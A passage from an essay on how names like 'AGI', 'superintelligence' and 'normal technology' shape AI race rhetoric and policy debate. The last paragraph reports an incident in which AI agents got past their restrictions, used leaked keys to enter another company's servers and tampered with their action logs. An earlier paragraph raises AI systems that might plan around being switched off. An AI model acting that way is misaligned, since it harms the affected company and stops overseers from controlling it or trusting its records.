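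Companies have used the race to AGI in arguments about policy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how OpenAI opposed some regulations, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, because it said they would hurt America's chances against China in that race. But the same argument can be made without the term "AGI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to win "the AI race" by innovating faster instead of copying European regulation. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump said that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Amodei prefers "powerful AI", but he too has argued that democracies should reach it before authoritarian states do.

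The race continued without a pause after executives announced that AGI had arrived, which suggests that people don't treat AGI as a finish line. Trump gave his speech less than three weeks after Brockman spoke of an "AGI era". Companies went on competing for customers and researchers, and governments still had military reasons to want better AI. The name "AGI" probably makes the race easier to describe, but these incentives would exist without the name.

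Opponents of racing use the same vocabulary as its supporters, so the names can't do much to favour either side. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that a race to AGI was under way in 2025. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing to AGI or superintelligence could encourage countries to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and could end with humanity losing control of AI.

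### The problem of separating names from events

AI improved rapidly while the names were spreading, which weakens all four historical claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this point against critics who say talk of existential risk created AI hype. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased interest and investment, and faster development then made more people worry about existential risk.

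Trump's executive order is a rare case where the name changed on a particular day but the systems stayed the same. Researchers have learned little from it so far because the public hasn't adopted the new name, which has evidently spread much faster in official documents than in ordinary speech. EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) reports that "artificial intelligence" still led Google searches in all 50 states.

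### The view that all these names mislead

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly but over decades, as people learned to use them. They reject the idea that AI is becoming a separate kind of being that people will have to control. In their view, the word "superintelligence" directs attention to how intelligent a machine is, when the important question is how much power people give it. They prefer policies that help society withstand accidents and misuse over policies that try to keep advanced AI from spreading.

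Their comparison is a useful correction to forecasts that predict AI will change the world based only on its test scores. However, the name "normal technology" also has an argument built into it, since accepting the name means accepting that familiar precautions will probably be enough.

Carlsmith's argument suggests a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Electricity can kill people, but it doesn't anticipate attempts to switch it off or plan around them. If some AI systems might do so, they pose a different problem from earlier technologies, and people need a name for them. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that such systems are unlikely, or that ordinary security measures would contain them, but both answers are predictions that need their own evidence.

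Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, argues more broadly in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that the field's metaphors "distort our cognitive understanding", misdirect public concern and derail law and policy. The problem starts with the term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy chose in 1955 while seeking funds for a summer workshop, largely to distinguish the project from the rival field of cybernetics. Another of Sinha's examples is "hallucination", which suggests that a model normally perceives the truth and sometimes fails to, although it produces true and false sentences by the same process.

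Sinha is right that this word explains the error poorly. The larger claim about public concern has less support. Hou and colleagues tested much the same idea and found little immediate effect, although they didn't study legislators or the influence of words over decades.

Sinha also objects to reports describing the Hugging Face incident as a "breakout" by "rogue" agents. But the incident is alarming even when described in plain language. Programs got past their restrictions, used leaked passwords or keys to enter another company's servers, and tampered with the logs of their actions. A security team would have to respond to this whether or not anyone called the programs intelligent.
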